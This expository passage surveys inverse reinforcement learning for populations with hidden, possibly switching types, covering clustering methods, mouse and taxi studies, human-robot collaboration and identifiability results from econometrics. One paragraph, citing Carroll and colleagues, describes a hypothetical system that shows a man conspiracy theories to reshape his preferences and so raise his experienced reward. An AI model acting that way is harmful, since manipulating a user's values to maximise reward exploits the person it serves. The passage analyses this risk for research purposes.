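Ess-InfoGAIL did best with the correct number of codes on every robot, and matched CoMI-IRL only on Hopper. The test with too many codes was harsh because the researchers created the extra labels by duplicating labelled trajectories, which presumably gave identical behaviour two different labels. CoMI-IRL's policies also earned significantly more reward than Ess-InfoGAIL's on all five robots.

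The transformer made a large difference on Reacher and Walker, where the same clustering algorithm applied to the raw trajectories scored 0.01 and 0.50, respectively. On Pusher and Hopper, clustering the raw trajectories already gave perfect results.

It made less difference to the rewards. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each learned reward and the true one, where 0 is a perfect match and about 0.71 means no correlation. On Pusher, the better version of CoMI-IRL scored 0.34 and the best version of Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.64. But clustering the raw trajectories gave 0.35, and it was not significantly worse than CoMI-IRL on the three other robots with comparable figures either. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning each cluster's reward separately. On Hopper, CoMI-IRL's reward still had a distance of 0.56 even though it sorted every trajectory correctly,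 so identifying the types correctly did not guarantee accurate rewards.

### When behaviour and reward come apart

Clustering by behaviour assumes that people who act alike want the same thing and people who act differently want different things. The second assumption fails in Reacher, a task in which a robot arm has to touch one of six targets. The true reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to the target, but CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters, two for each target, one with the elbow bent upwards and the other with it bent downwards.

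Mone and colleagues treat the two elbow positions as strategies, and count finding them as an advantage because a user can then choose between them. But the positions may not be strategies, because the elbow may simply have stayed on the side where it began. The joints start at random angles in Fu and colleagues' version of the task, on which this one is based.

The split also made the rewards worse. Each cluster's reward penalised the other elbow position, and the average EPIC distance was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, lower than for any combined reward from the other methods. But this requires knowing which clusters share a target, which is what an analyst studying real people is trying to find out.

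Clustering by behaviour can separate walkers who have the same goal but different starting points. For example, two people who want to reach a café in the middle of a park will walk in opposite directions if they enter by opposite gates. EM does not need separate types for them, because a single reward for reaching the café makes both routes likely.

The opposite failure, grouping different types together, is worse because it produces pooled rewards. On a dry day, type A and type B walkers all go straight. A method that clusters each day's walk by its appearance puts these walks in one group and learns a reward that leaves out puddles. EM cannot separate the types on dry days either, but if it assigns a type to each person, it can use that person's wet days to interpret their dry ones.

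Sorting people before learning rewards also makes errors permanent. K-means gave a detour rate of 0.15 for type B walkers, which EM could correct because the clusters were only a starting point. A method that stops at the clusters keeps that rate, which gives a reward gap of −1.75 instead of −1.39. Recruiting more walkers would not correct this, but watching each walker for longer would, because fewer would end up in the wrong group.

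## Types that change over time

Watching a walker for longer helps only if she keeps the same type. Suppose instead that she minds puddles for a while, stops minding them, and then starts again. In 100 walks she might take 55 detours. An analyst who assumes she has been type A (detours on 90 per cent of walks) or type B (20 per cent) throughout will be more than 99.99 per cent sure she is type B, although a type B walker would take only about 20 detours.

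### A hidden chain of types

A switching model lets the type change from one step to the next. Write $z_t$ for a person's type at step $t$. The probability of starting in type $k$ is $\rho_k$, and the probability of moving from type $k$ to type $l$ between one step and the next is $\Lambda_{kl}$. Nobody observes the types, so the likelihood of a person's record is a sum over every sequence of types she might have gone through:

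$$P(D_i) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T} \rho_{z_1}\,\pi_{z_1}(a_{i1} \mid s_{i1}) \prod_{t=2}^{T} \Lambda_{z_{t-1} z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$$

If people never switch types, only $K$ type sequences are possible, and the formula reduces to the mixture with one fixed type per person. If the next type does not depend on the current one, the formula reduces to the model that draws a new type at each crossing, which could not detect the walkers' types. Moods that last for a while fall between these two cases.

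With two types and 500 steps there are $2^{500}$ sequences, far too many to list. The forward–backward algorithm gets the same sum in about $TK^2$ operations by working through the record once in each direction:

$$F_t(k) = \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)\sum_l F_{t-1}(l)\,\Lambda_{lk}, \qquad B_t(k) = \sum_l \Lambda_{kl}\,\pi_l(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\,B_{t+1}(l)$$

The forward pass starts from $F_1(k) = \rho_k\,\pi_k(a_1 \mid s_1)$ and the backward pass from $B_T(k) = 1$. $F_t(k)$ covers the choices up to step $t$, and $B_t(k)$ covers the later ones. The probability that the person was in type $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to $F_t(k)\,B_t(k)$. This calculation replaces the E-step of EM. The M-step refits each reward with one weight per step instead of one per person, and re-estimates $\Lambda_{kl}$ from the expected number of moves between types.

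The table gives the probability that a walker was in mood A on each of six walks. She has a 10 per cent chance of changing mood between walks, and she detours on the first three walks and goes straight on the last three.

| Walk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | detour | detour | detour | straight | straight | straight |
| Type fixed for life | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
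| Switching, earlier and current walks only | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Switching, all six walks | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Later walks can change the estimate of her mood on earlier ones. After three detours, she looks almost certain to be in mood A, with a 4 per cent chance that she was in mood B on the third walk. Once she has then gone straight three times, that chance rises to 24 per cent. The switching model gives her whole record about eight times the probability that the fixed-type model does.

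### Same detour rate, different people

Whether people switch types can't be determined from the overall detour rate. Here are ten walks by two people with stable types and ten walks by two people with moods, where D is a detour and S is straight on.

| Walker | Walks | Detours |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, type A | D D D D S D D D D D | 9 |
| Stable, type B | S S D S S S S D S S | 2 |
| Switcher, mood A then B | D D D D D S S D S S | 6 |
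| Switcher, mood B then A | S S D S S D D D S D | 5 |

Each pair takes 11 detours in 20 walks, or 55 per cent, but the pairs differ in how well a walker's early choices predict her late ones. For stable types, the first walk predicts the twentieth as well as it predicts the second, whereas for switchers it predicts later walks less and less well. If each switcher has a 10 per cent chance of changing mood between one walk and the next, the correlation across the population between two of a switcher's choices $h$ walks apart is $0.49 \times 0.8^h$.

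| Walks apart | Two stable groups | Switchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Two walks per person are not enough for this test, because stable types with slightly closer detour rates would also give a correlation of 0.40. Three walks are enough in principle if the analyst keeps their order. Among 2,000 switchers, about 166 would detour twice and then go straight, but only 127 would detour, go straight, and detour again. Stable types of any kind would produce the two orders equally often. The earlier tables lack this evidence because they show only the number of detours.

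Real people probably have both lasting tastes and passing moods. If so, the correlation falls at first and then levels off above zero, at a level that reflects the lasting tastes. But other things also make neighbouring choices alike. For example, a wet week deepens the puddle for everyone, so the state has to include the puddle's depth. Habit can also produce a similar decay, and telling it apart from types requires further conditions, which the next section covers.

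### Switching that depends on the situation

People often change their minds for a reason the observer can see. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, give the example of a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. They therefore let the switching probability depend on the state:

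$$\Lambda_{kl}(s) = \frac{e^{\omega_{kl}^\top \psi(s)}}{\sum_m e^{\omega_{km}^\top \psi(s)}}$$

Here $\psi(s)$ lists features that might prompt a switch, and $\omega_{kl}$ holds their weights, with the weights for one destination type fixed at zero. Because the same weights apply everywhere, the model can predict switching in places where it has no data. In a simulated grid, a traveller heading for a destination turned back at barriers with probability 0.269 and almost never elsewhere. The researchers deleted every trajectory that passed through one barrier, and the model still closely estimated the switching probabilities there.

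Their test on people used GPS records of 59 taxi trips in Singapore, all with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. They fitted two reward functions and let switching between them depend on the taxi's speed. One favoured driving directly to the destination, with a weight of −49 on distance from it. The other favoured two particular roads, one of them off the shortest route. Drivers following the first rarely switched, while drivers following the second tended to switch to the first when moving fast. EM with one type per trip did not recover the detour, and both of the reward functions it learned favoured driving directly.

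The switching model also gave the trips a higher likelihood, but the researchers calculated that likelihood over all 59 trips, including the ones they had used for fitting. This gave the switching model an advantage, because it contains the fixed-type model as a special case. In the trip the researchers illustrate, the driver leaves a slow uphill slip road, turns towards the detour and then "switches" to driving directly. That switch may not reflect a change of type, since a driver who had planned the whole route before setting off would have left the same record.

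### Mice with several intentions

Much of the later work on switching rewards studies animals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) presents hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The method uses a plain Markov chain, in which switching does not depend on the state, but it needs much less computation to fit each reward. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the observed action frequencies directly give the differences in $Q$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state then leaves a set of linear equations for the reward.

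In one experiment, nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse chose correctly about three times in four, the researchers moved the water to the other spout. They fitted a model with three intentions to 64 sessions, using each mouse's last three choices and outcomes as the state.

| Intention | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after a success, switches after a failure | 86% |
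| Disengaged | Stays after a success, picks at random after a failure | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches whatever happened | 56% |
| All trials | | 74% |

The differences in accuracy are weaker evidence than they look. Staying after a success and switching after a failure is the best strategy in this task, so a method that groups trials by strategy will put many of the correct choices under "exploitation". Models with several intentions predicted held-out sessions substantially better than a model with one, which is stronger evidence that mice switch between strategies. But a thirsty mouse presumably wants water under all three strategies, so the fitted rewards may describe how it searches for water rather than what it wants.

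The number of intentions is also uncertain. The Bayesian information criterion supported both two and three reasonably well, and Zhu and colleagues chose three partly because it made biological sense. For recordings of mice in a 127-node maze, they used the same criterion and chose two, "thirsty" and "tired". Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, cut recordings from the same experiment into longer pieces and chose three: seeking water, going home and exploring.

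Ke and colleagues also show that a detail missing from the model can look like a change in the mouse's goal. The maze gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave. A reward that depends only on the mouse's current location cannot represent this, so they let the reward depend on the previous location as well. They also let the switching between goals depend on location. Simpler versions of their model divided the recordings into many short spells, including some of "seeking water" in which the mouse never reached the water. The full version found longer spells that mostly ended at the water or at home.

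Even a memory of two locations is short for tracking something like fatigue. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* replaces the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network, which can keep a summary of the whole history. Its held-out log-likelihood on the maze recordings was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. However, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, which is what the model is supposed to predict. On recordings of people steering robot arms, the model found four intentions: approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Someone moving a cup presumably wants the cup moved throughout, so these are better described as stages of a plan than as changes in what the person wants.

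### A robot that allows for fatigue

A robot working beside someone has to judge her current type before it sees what she does next, so it can use only the forward half of the calculation. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee, 2025) presents a model for this situation. Each team member knows its own type and keeps a belief about the other's, which it updates after each action it observes. The team shares one reward function that depends on the members' types, and an adversarial method learns this function from demonstrations by teams.

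*Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sengadu Suresh, 2024), an earlier account of the work, describes a person and a robot arm removing blemished onions from opposite sides of a conveyor belt. The person's type is either fresh or fatigued. When she is fatigued, she stops, and the robot should speed up until she recovers. It should not always work that fast, because fast movements use more energy and are riskier for someone working nearby.

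Across 1,000 simulated episodes, Sengadu Suresh compared the method with a version that had no types. The team sorted an average of 56 onions per episode with types and 45 without, compared with 64 for the simulated experts. Five people then sorted 15 onions at a time with a real robot, three times with each version, and the version with types was faster.

These results show that a robot is more useful if it responds to fatigue, but they provide little evidence about whether it can detect fatigue from how someone works. Tired participants gave the camera a thumbs-down, stood idle, and gave a thumbs-up when ready to resume. The simulated workers used the same signals. Without these signals, a robot would have to distinguish a tired worker from one who was inspecting an onion carefully or who had stopped caring about the job. Distinguishing fatigue from not caring matters most for learning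 values, because a tired worker still wants the onions sorted.

### Noise, a mood or a change of values

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people contradict themselves on a serious question. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, they asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison.

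Some of this looks like noise, since people were less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, as the Boltzmann model predicts. If people's preferences were fixed and only noise varied their answers, two sessions a week apart would agree as well as two sessions a day apart. But when the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, the models agreed less as the sessions got further apart. The effect was weak (a correlation of −0.12), but it is the same kind of evidence as the fading correlation among the walkers.

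The cause of the drift is much harder to establish. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or still working out what they thought, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell from choices alone which happened to a given person, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

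A switching model can distinguish moods from lasting changes only if the record is long enough to show whether the old type returns. Moods recur, but after a change of values the probability of returning to the old type is close to zero. In Zhu and colleagues' maze data, mice that had turned for home rarely went back to look for water before the recording ended. The recording alone would suggest that they had permanently lost interest in water, though they would be thirsty again the next day. Two weeks of answers about kidneys could likewise lead an analyst to mistake a mood for a lasting change.

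The right response to an apparent change in someone's preferences depends on its cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. If the second request is a passing craving, the assistant arguably ought to refuse, as she asked. If she has reconsidered how she wants to live, it should probably place the order. If she tapped the wrong button, it should check with her. The assistant observes the same two requests in all three cases.

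An assistant can also influence which type a person becomes, so knowing the cause is not enough. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing, which gives him a reward of −100, but it turns him into someone who gets a reward of 100 from each further showing. If the system maximises his reward as he experiences it at each step, it will convert him whenever more than two steps remain. If it maximises his initial reward function, it will leave him alone, but it would also keep showing conspiracy theories to a man who already believed them. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

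This problem does not arise when switching models are only fitted to past behaviour, because they treat the switching probabilities as facts about the person. But a system that acts on the fitted rewards can change those probabilities. Suppose a navigation app could nudge a walker into mood A or mood B. Her choices show how much she prefers one path to the other within each mood, but not which mood is better for her, so the app could not use her behaviour to choose between the moods.

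## When mixed behaviour reveals the separate types

An algorithm such as EM produces types and rewards from any data set, even when a very different set of types would explain the data equally well. To trust the result, an analyst has to justify inferring each type's policy and mixing weight from the mixed records, and then a reward function from each policy. Inferring a reward from a policy is ambiguous even for one person, as Ng and Russell found, but the mixed policies can often be separated without ambiguity. For the walkers, three crossings each are enough to separate the policies, but two are not, however many walkers are observed.

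### Identifiability and label switching

A model's parameters are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them uniquely, that is, if no two settings give every possible record the same probability. Unlimited data here means records from an unlimited number of people, with the length of each record fixed. Identifiability does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the right parameters, since EM can still stop at a poor local optimum.

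If the analyst swaps the names of type A and type B, along with their detour rates and weights, every record keeps the same probability, so the names always remain ambiguous. Statisticians call this label switching, and they count a mixture as identifiable if nothing else is ambiguous.

Label switching is harmless if the analyst fixes an order, such as by always giving the name A to the type with the higher detour rate. Ordering the types by weight is also common, but it fails for the walkers because the two weights are equal. Without a fixed order, a Bayesian sampler may swap the names halfway through its run. Averaging over the run would then give both types a detour rate of 55 per cent, the same as in the pooled fit.

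### One, two and three crossings

With one crossing per walker, the data show only that 55 per cent of walkers detoured. Perhaps every walker detours 55 per cent of the time, or perhaps 55 per cent of walkers always detour and the rest never do.

A second crossing shows how often people repeat themselves. A walker with detour rate $p$ detours twice with probability $p^2$, so the share of walkers who do so is $0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.425$. This fixes the variance of the detour rates at $0.425 - 0.55^2 = 0.1225$, and their standard deviation at 0.35. But a mean and a variance cannot determine three unknowns, namely two rates and a weight. If $\rho$ is type A's weight, the following rates fit the data perfectly:

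$$p_A = 0.55 + 0.35\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad p_B = 0.55 - 0.35\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The true weight of 0.5 gives rates of 0.90 and 0.20. A weight of 0.4 gives rates of 0.979 and 0.264, and observing more walkers could never rule it out. Any weight between about 0.38 and 0.71 gives rates between 0 and 1.

If there really are two types, two crossings still narrow the possibilities. In all these fits, type A detours at least 77 per cent of the time and type B at most 28 per cent. The observer therefore knows that one type prefers the detour and the other does not, but not which type is more common.

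Observing a third crossing distinguishes the true types from the rival types. The share of walkers who detour all three times is 0.369 with the true types and 0.386 with the rival types. The difference is larger among walkers with mixed records, as the expected numbers for 2,000 walkers show.

| Detours in three crossings | Weight 0.5, rates 0.90 and 0.20 | Weight 0.4, rates 0.979 and 0.264 |
|---|---|---|
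| 0 | 513 | 478 |
| 1 | 411 | 516 |
| 2 | 339 | 234 |
| 3 | 737 | 772 |

Among the fits that match the first two crossings, the share with three detours falls steadily as type A's weight rises, so only one weight can match the observed share.

### Counting equations and unknowns

The same problem arises in medicine when doctors have several imperfect tests for a disease and no way to establish who has it. Hall and Zhou (2003), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture*, asked whether the test results alone could reveal how common the disease is and how each test behaves in sick and healthy patients, without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. With two tests, infinitely many answers generally fit the results, and they vary along two free parameters. With three or more, only one answer fits, apart from swapping the names of the groups.

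Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, explain the result by counting. Suppose each type's detour rate can differ between crossings. With $T$ crossings, there are two rates per crossing and one weight, so there are $2T + 1$ unknowns. The share of walkers who detour on every crossing in a given non-empty set provides one equation, so the data give $2^T - 1$ equations.

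| Crossings | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Equal numbers do not guarantee a unique solution, but here one can solve the equations directly. Code a detour as 1 and going straight as 0, and let $d_t$ be the difference between the two types' rates at crossing $t$. The covariance between crossings 1 and 2 is $c_{12} = \rho(1-\rho)\,d_1 d_2$, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Let $\kappa$ be the average, across walkers, of the product of all three deviations from the mean. It equals $\rho(1-\rho)(1-2\rho)\,d_1 d_2 d_3$, so the unknown differences cancel in the ratio

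$$\frac{\kappa^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\rho)^2}{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

The observer can compute the left-hand side from the records and solve the equation for $\rho$, although $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ fit equally well (label switching). For the walkers, $\kappa$ is zero, so $\rho$ must be 0.5. The observer can then calculate the rates from the covariances and means.

The method fails if the types behave identically at one crossing, perhaps because the path was dry. Two of the covariances are then zero, so the ratio is undefined, and the observer effectively has only two crossings. Hall and Zhou rule this out by requiring that no two measurements be independent across the population.

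Their other main assumption is that the measurements are independent within each type. This is reasonable if everybody in a type has the same detour rate, but not if the type includes people with different rates. In medicine, for example, severely ill patients may fail every test while mildly ill ones fail few, which makes the results correlated among the sick. Hall and Zhou give examples in which the groups contain hidden variation and no number of tests would identify the components.

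Three crossings per walker are too few to test this assumption, because two types fit the data perfectly even when tastes vary smoothly. A fourth crossing makes a test possible. If detour rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, 20 per cent of walkers would detour exactly twice in four crossings. With the two types that fit the first three crossings, the figure would be 16.7 per cent.

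Identifying more types requires longer records. Hall, Neeman and colleagues (2005), in *Nonparametric inference in multivariate mixtures*, argue that for any number of types, some number of measurements is enough to identify them. For constant detour rates, Kasahara and Shimotsu's rule is that $2K - 1$ crossings are enough for $K$ types, so five crossings are enough for three types.

### When the puddle changes depth

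Real choices usually provide more information than this because people face different situations. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) show in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* that three periods can be enough to identify more than two types if the situations vary enough and the types respond to them differently.

Their method uses matrices of observed shares. For the original walkers, with only one kind of puddle, the matrices are

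$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.55 \\ 0.55 & 0.425 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.425 \\ 0.425 & 0.3685 \end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ describes the second and third crossings. It contains the share of walkers who detoured on either one (0.55) and on both (0.425), with 1 standing for everybody. $M_1$ contains the same shares, but counts only walkers who also detoured on the first crossing. Counting only those walkers multiplies type A's contribution to every entry by 0.9 and type B's by 0.2. The eigenvalues of $M^{-1}M_1$ recover these multipliers. They solve

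$$p^2 - 1.1p + 0.18 = 0$$

and the solutions are 0.9 and 0.2. The observer has found both detour rates from shares she can count, without guessing a starting point or running EM.

Each additional situation adds a row and a column to the matrices, which can allow them to distinguish one more type. Suppose the puddle is sometimes shallow and sometimes deep. Type A detours 90 per cent of the time and type B 20 per cent at either depth, while a new type C detours round 30 per cent of shallow puddles and 80 per cent of deep ones. Three crossings are now enough to identify the three types, whereas five would be needed if the depth never changed. But if type C detoured 55 per cent of the time at both depths, depth would carry no information about type, and the observer would need five crossings again.

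The result depends on several assumptions:

- A choice depends on the current situation and the person's type, but not on the person's previous choice.
- Any situation can follow any other.
- Actions have the same effects for every type.
- The types' first observations differ. Otherwise the method needs a fourth period.
- No type's pattern of responses is a weighted combination of the other types' patterns.

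The condition on responses fails only by coincidence, for example if type C's rates at both depths are exact averages of the other two types' rates. Statisticians call such a model generically identifiable, because the exceptions form a set of measure zero. The estimates can still be very imprecise if the rates are close to such an exception.

The matrices also give some evidence about the number of types. If all walkers had the same detour rate, 30.25 per cent of them would detour on both the second and third crossings, and $M$ would have a determinant of zero. The actual figure is 42.5 per cent, so there are at least two types. There may be more, as Bunting (2023) points out in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* that in general the data give only a lower bound on the number of types.

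### Telling types from habits

Two crossings cannot distinguish types from habits. If all walkers were alike, and each detoured 77 per cent of the time after a detour and 28 per cent of the time after going straight, they would produce the same records over two crossings as types A and B.

A third crossing distinguishes these two explanations because habits, like passing moods, make the order of choices matter. Among 2,000 walkers with habits, about 193 would detour twice and then go straight, while 69 would detour, go straight and detour again. With fixed types and no habits, both figures would be 113.

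Real walkers may have both habits and types, and their habits may differ in strength. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that six periods are enough in that case. They select people whose first, third and fifth observations are identical, such as walkers who detoured on all three days. Within each type, the choices on the second, fourth and sixth days are then independent of one another, because each choice depends only on the previous one and the analyst has held the days in between fixed. This gives the three independent measurements that the earlier argument needs. Repeating the process for walkers who went straight on the first, third and fifth days recovers the rest of each type's policy.

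This works only if past choices matter just one step back and their effect stays the same over time. A walker who needs a week of detours to form a habit breaks the first condition, and one whose habits strengthen with age breaks the second. Six periods may be more than necessary, because the argument doesn't use most of the records. The theorem also covers types whose actions have different effects, such as skilled and unskilled drivers, if their behaviour and its results differ enough.

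Once the policies are identified, the analyst can treat each type as a single person. Kasahara and Shimotsu remark that hidden types then add no ambiguity to the model. Whatever prevents an analyst from recovering one person's reward from her policy still applies to each type.

### Hidden types in economics

Economists needed to answer these questions in practice long before the theorems were proved. Suppose that half of unemployed workers have a 50 per cent chance of finding a job each month and half have a 10 per cent chance. In the first month, 30 per cent find work. Of those still looking, 24 per cent find work in the second month and 19 per cent in the third, because the workers with better chances tend to leave first. An economist who ignored types would conclude that long unemployment makes people harder to employ, even though no worker's chances have changed.

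Singer and Heckman (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, found that estimates were very sensitive to the distribution a researcher assumed for hidden differences between people. They developed a method that estimates this distribution from the data. For a sample of unemployed workers, it gave results in line with the standard theory of job search, while conventional methods did not. This is encouraging, but it supports the method only to the extent that the theory is correct.

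Kitamura and Laage (2018) note in *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures* that, in applications, the estimated distribution usually consists of a few points. The method therefore often leads back to a handful of types. According to *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity*, many researchers allow at most two points, or stop adding points when they run into computational problems. So the number of types in a published model may reflect what was convenient to compute.

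Singer and Heckman's method still assumes a particular form for each type's behaviour. Kitamura and Laage show that this assumption is sometimes unnecessary, and that one observation per person can be enough to separate the types. Their main result concerns a continuous outcome, such as the time a walker takes to get home. Each type's average time must respond differently to something observable, such as rainfall, while the random variation around that average stays the same. A single yes-or-no choice does not satisfy this condition, because its variation changes whenever its average does.

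Keane and Wolpin's career model used repeated choices instead. In it, a man's type could make him well suited to one occupation and badly suited to another. If such types explain 90 per cent of the variance in lifetime utility, most of the inequality between the men already existed when their recorded careers began.

The six-period theorem does not directly cover this model, even though the records span eleven years. The theorem requires rules that stay the same over time, whereas in this model schooling and experience change what a man can earn later, and his choices also depend on his age. Kasahara and Shimotsu observe that applied researchers rarely provide a formal analysis of identification. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much a figure like 90 per cent depends on the data and how much on the assumed form of the model.

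*Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends the theory to rules that change over time, and to people who choose an amount as well as an option, such as how much to spend and whether to work. If workers spend more than non-workers, it may be because work leads people to spend, or because people who like spending are more likely to work.

He first identifies the permanent types, using more than six observations per person. Passing changes in taste can still affect both work and spending decisions, so he then uses the person's previous work decision to separate them. If changing jobs or leaving work is costly, that previous decision affects whether she works now. Given her type and circumstances, it must affect her current spending only through whether she works now. This is a strong requirement. Somebody who worked last year may also have more savings, so the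 model has to include savings among the circumstances.

### Types on a continuous scale

People may not fall into a finite number of types. Bunting shows that a short record can identify a continuous distribution of tastes, even when people differ in several ways at once. This result requires situations that vary continuously, so it does not contradict the earlier result that two types can reproduce any three crossings of a puddle that never changes.

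Suppose the reward gap for the detour depends on the puddle's depth, which walkers mind to different degrees, and the detour's length, which they all dislike equally. For each combination of depth and length, the share of walkers who detour is an average over their tastes. If the analyst knows how much people dislike extra distance, and tastes are unrelated to the puddles people meet, Bunting's theorem implies that no two distributions of taste give the same shares for every combination. The analyst needs to observe only some range of depths and lengths.

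The proof relies on the exact form of the choice model instead of long records. It assumes the extreme value shocks behind the Boltzmann formula, payoffs that are weighted sums of features, a known discount factor, and actions that have the same effects for everybody. If walkers depart from the Boltzmann formula because of habit or near-identical paths, the theorem does not guarantee that the estimated tastes are the true ones. Under these assumptions, the data also determine the number of types if that number is finite.

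### From unlimited data to a thousand trajectories

Types that are identifiable in theory can still be impossible to estimate in practice. With 2,000 walkers and three crossings each, the standard error on type A's weight is about 1.6 percentage points. If the two detour rates were 65 and 45 per cent instead of 90 and 20, the same precision would take about 3.5 million walkers. The evidence that the third crossing adds shrinks with the cube of the difference between the rates, so the number of people needed grows roughly with the inverse sixth power of that difference. Hall and Zhou saw a similar problem in simulations with three measurements. When the two groups were close together, increasing the sample from 500 to 1,000 barely improved their estimates.

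In *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) prove how much data is enough for a four-step method that clusters whole trajectories.

1. The method takes two stretches of each trajectory, far enough apart to be nearly independent. In each stretch, it estimates how likely each next state is after each state and action.
2. It multiplies the two estimates together and averages the products over all trajectories. The errors in the two stretches are nearly unrelated, so they tend to cancel. The main directions of variation in the result span a space with only $K$ dimensions, one for each type.
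3. It measures the distances between trajectories in this small space, links the pairs that are close, and applies spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links inside them.
4. It fits a model to each cluster, and can then refine the clusters by EM.

Averaging over trajectories uses the same kind of evidence as the share of walkers who detour twice (42.5 per cent). Repetition across thousands of walkers reveals the pattern of types, even though one repeated choice reveals little about an individual walker.

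The guarantee requires the types to be separated. For every pair of types, there must be some state and action that both types reach at least a share $\alpha$ of the time, and after which their next-state probabilities differ by at least $\Delta$. Let $f$ be the weight of the rarest type, $S$ the number of states, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ the mixing time, which is roughly how long a trajectory takes to forget where it started. Leaving out logarithms and constant factors, the method labels every trajectory correctly with high probability if

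$$\text{number of trajectories} \gtrsim \frac{K^2 S}{f^2 \alpha^3 \Delta^8}, \qquad \text{length of each} \gtrsim \frac{K^{3/2}\, t_{\text{mix}}}{\alpha^3 \Delta^6}$$

Apart from logarithmic factors, the required length does not depend directly on the number of states, so the trajectories can be much too short to visit every state. But similar types again require much more data, since halving $\Delta$ multiplies the required number of trajectories by 256 and their length by 64. Kausik and colleagues call these bounds conservative, so the bounds are more useful for understanding what makes the problem hard than for planning a study.

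The method labelled 96.6 per cent of trajectories correctly on average in tests on 1,000 trajectories from two versions of an 8-by-8 grid with a mixing time of about 25 steps. EM from random starts averaged 73.2 per cent, and guessing would get about half right. The clustering improved sharply once trajectories reached 60 to 70 steps, or nearly three mixing times. The gap in accuracy is further evidence that random starts are a serious weakness of EM, since the new method also used EM, but only to refine clusters it had already found.

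The two types in this experiment had the same reward and followed the same policy. They differed in where their moves led, because one grid was more likely to push the traveller into a bad square. The separation condition, as stated, does not hold for people who have different rewards but act in the same world, because an action taken in a given place has the same effects whoever takes it.

The theorem still applies if the analyst treats each combination of a state and an action as a single state. The probability of moving from one combination to the next is then

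$$P_k(s',a' \mid s,a) = T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_k(a' \mid s')$$

which differs between types when their policies differ. This turns the problem into a mixture of Markov chains, a case that Kausik and colleagues' guarantee includes. Separation now means that both types often reach some combination after which they tend to choose differently. The number of trajectories has to grow with the number of combinations instead of the number of states. The 96.6 per cent figure does not carry over, since nobody in that experiment differed in policy.

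Types with very different goals can fail even this version of the condition. If one type always walks to the café and another to the station, they may rarely reach the same place. Such types are easy to tell apart by where they go. The method can optionally use that information, but the guarantee does not cover this option.

### Knowing the types without knowing who belongs to them

An observer can learn the population's types from three crossings per walker, but she cannot always tell which type a particular walker is. Even if she has watched so many walkers that she knows both detour rates and both weights exactly, she can only assign each new walker to the more probable type.

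| Crossings by the new walker | Share of walkers in the wrong type |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

Only a longer record of the same walker reduces these errors. If the two types detour on 65 and 45 per cent of crossings, classifying walkers from three crossings each would put 35 per cent of them in the wrong type. Reducing the error to about 7 per cent would take roughly 50 crossings per walker.

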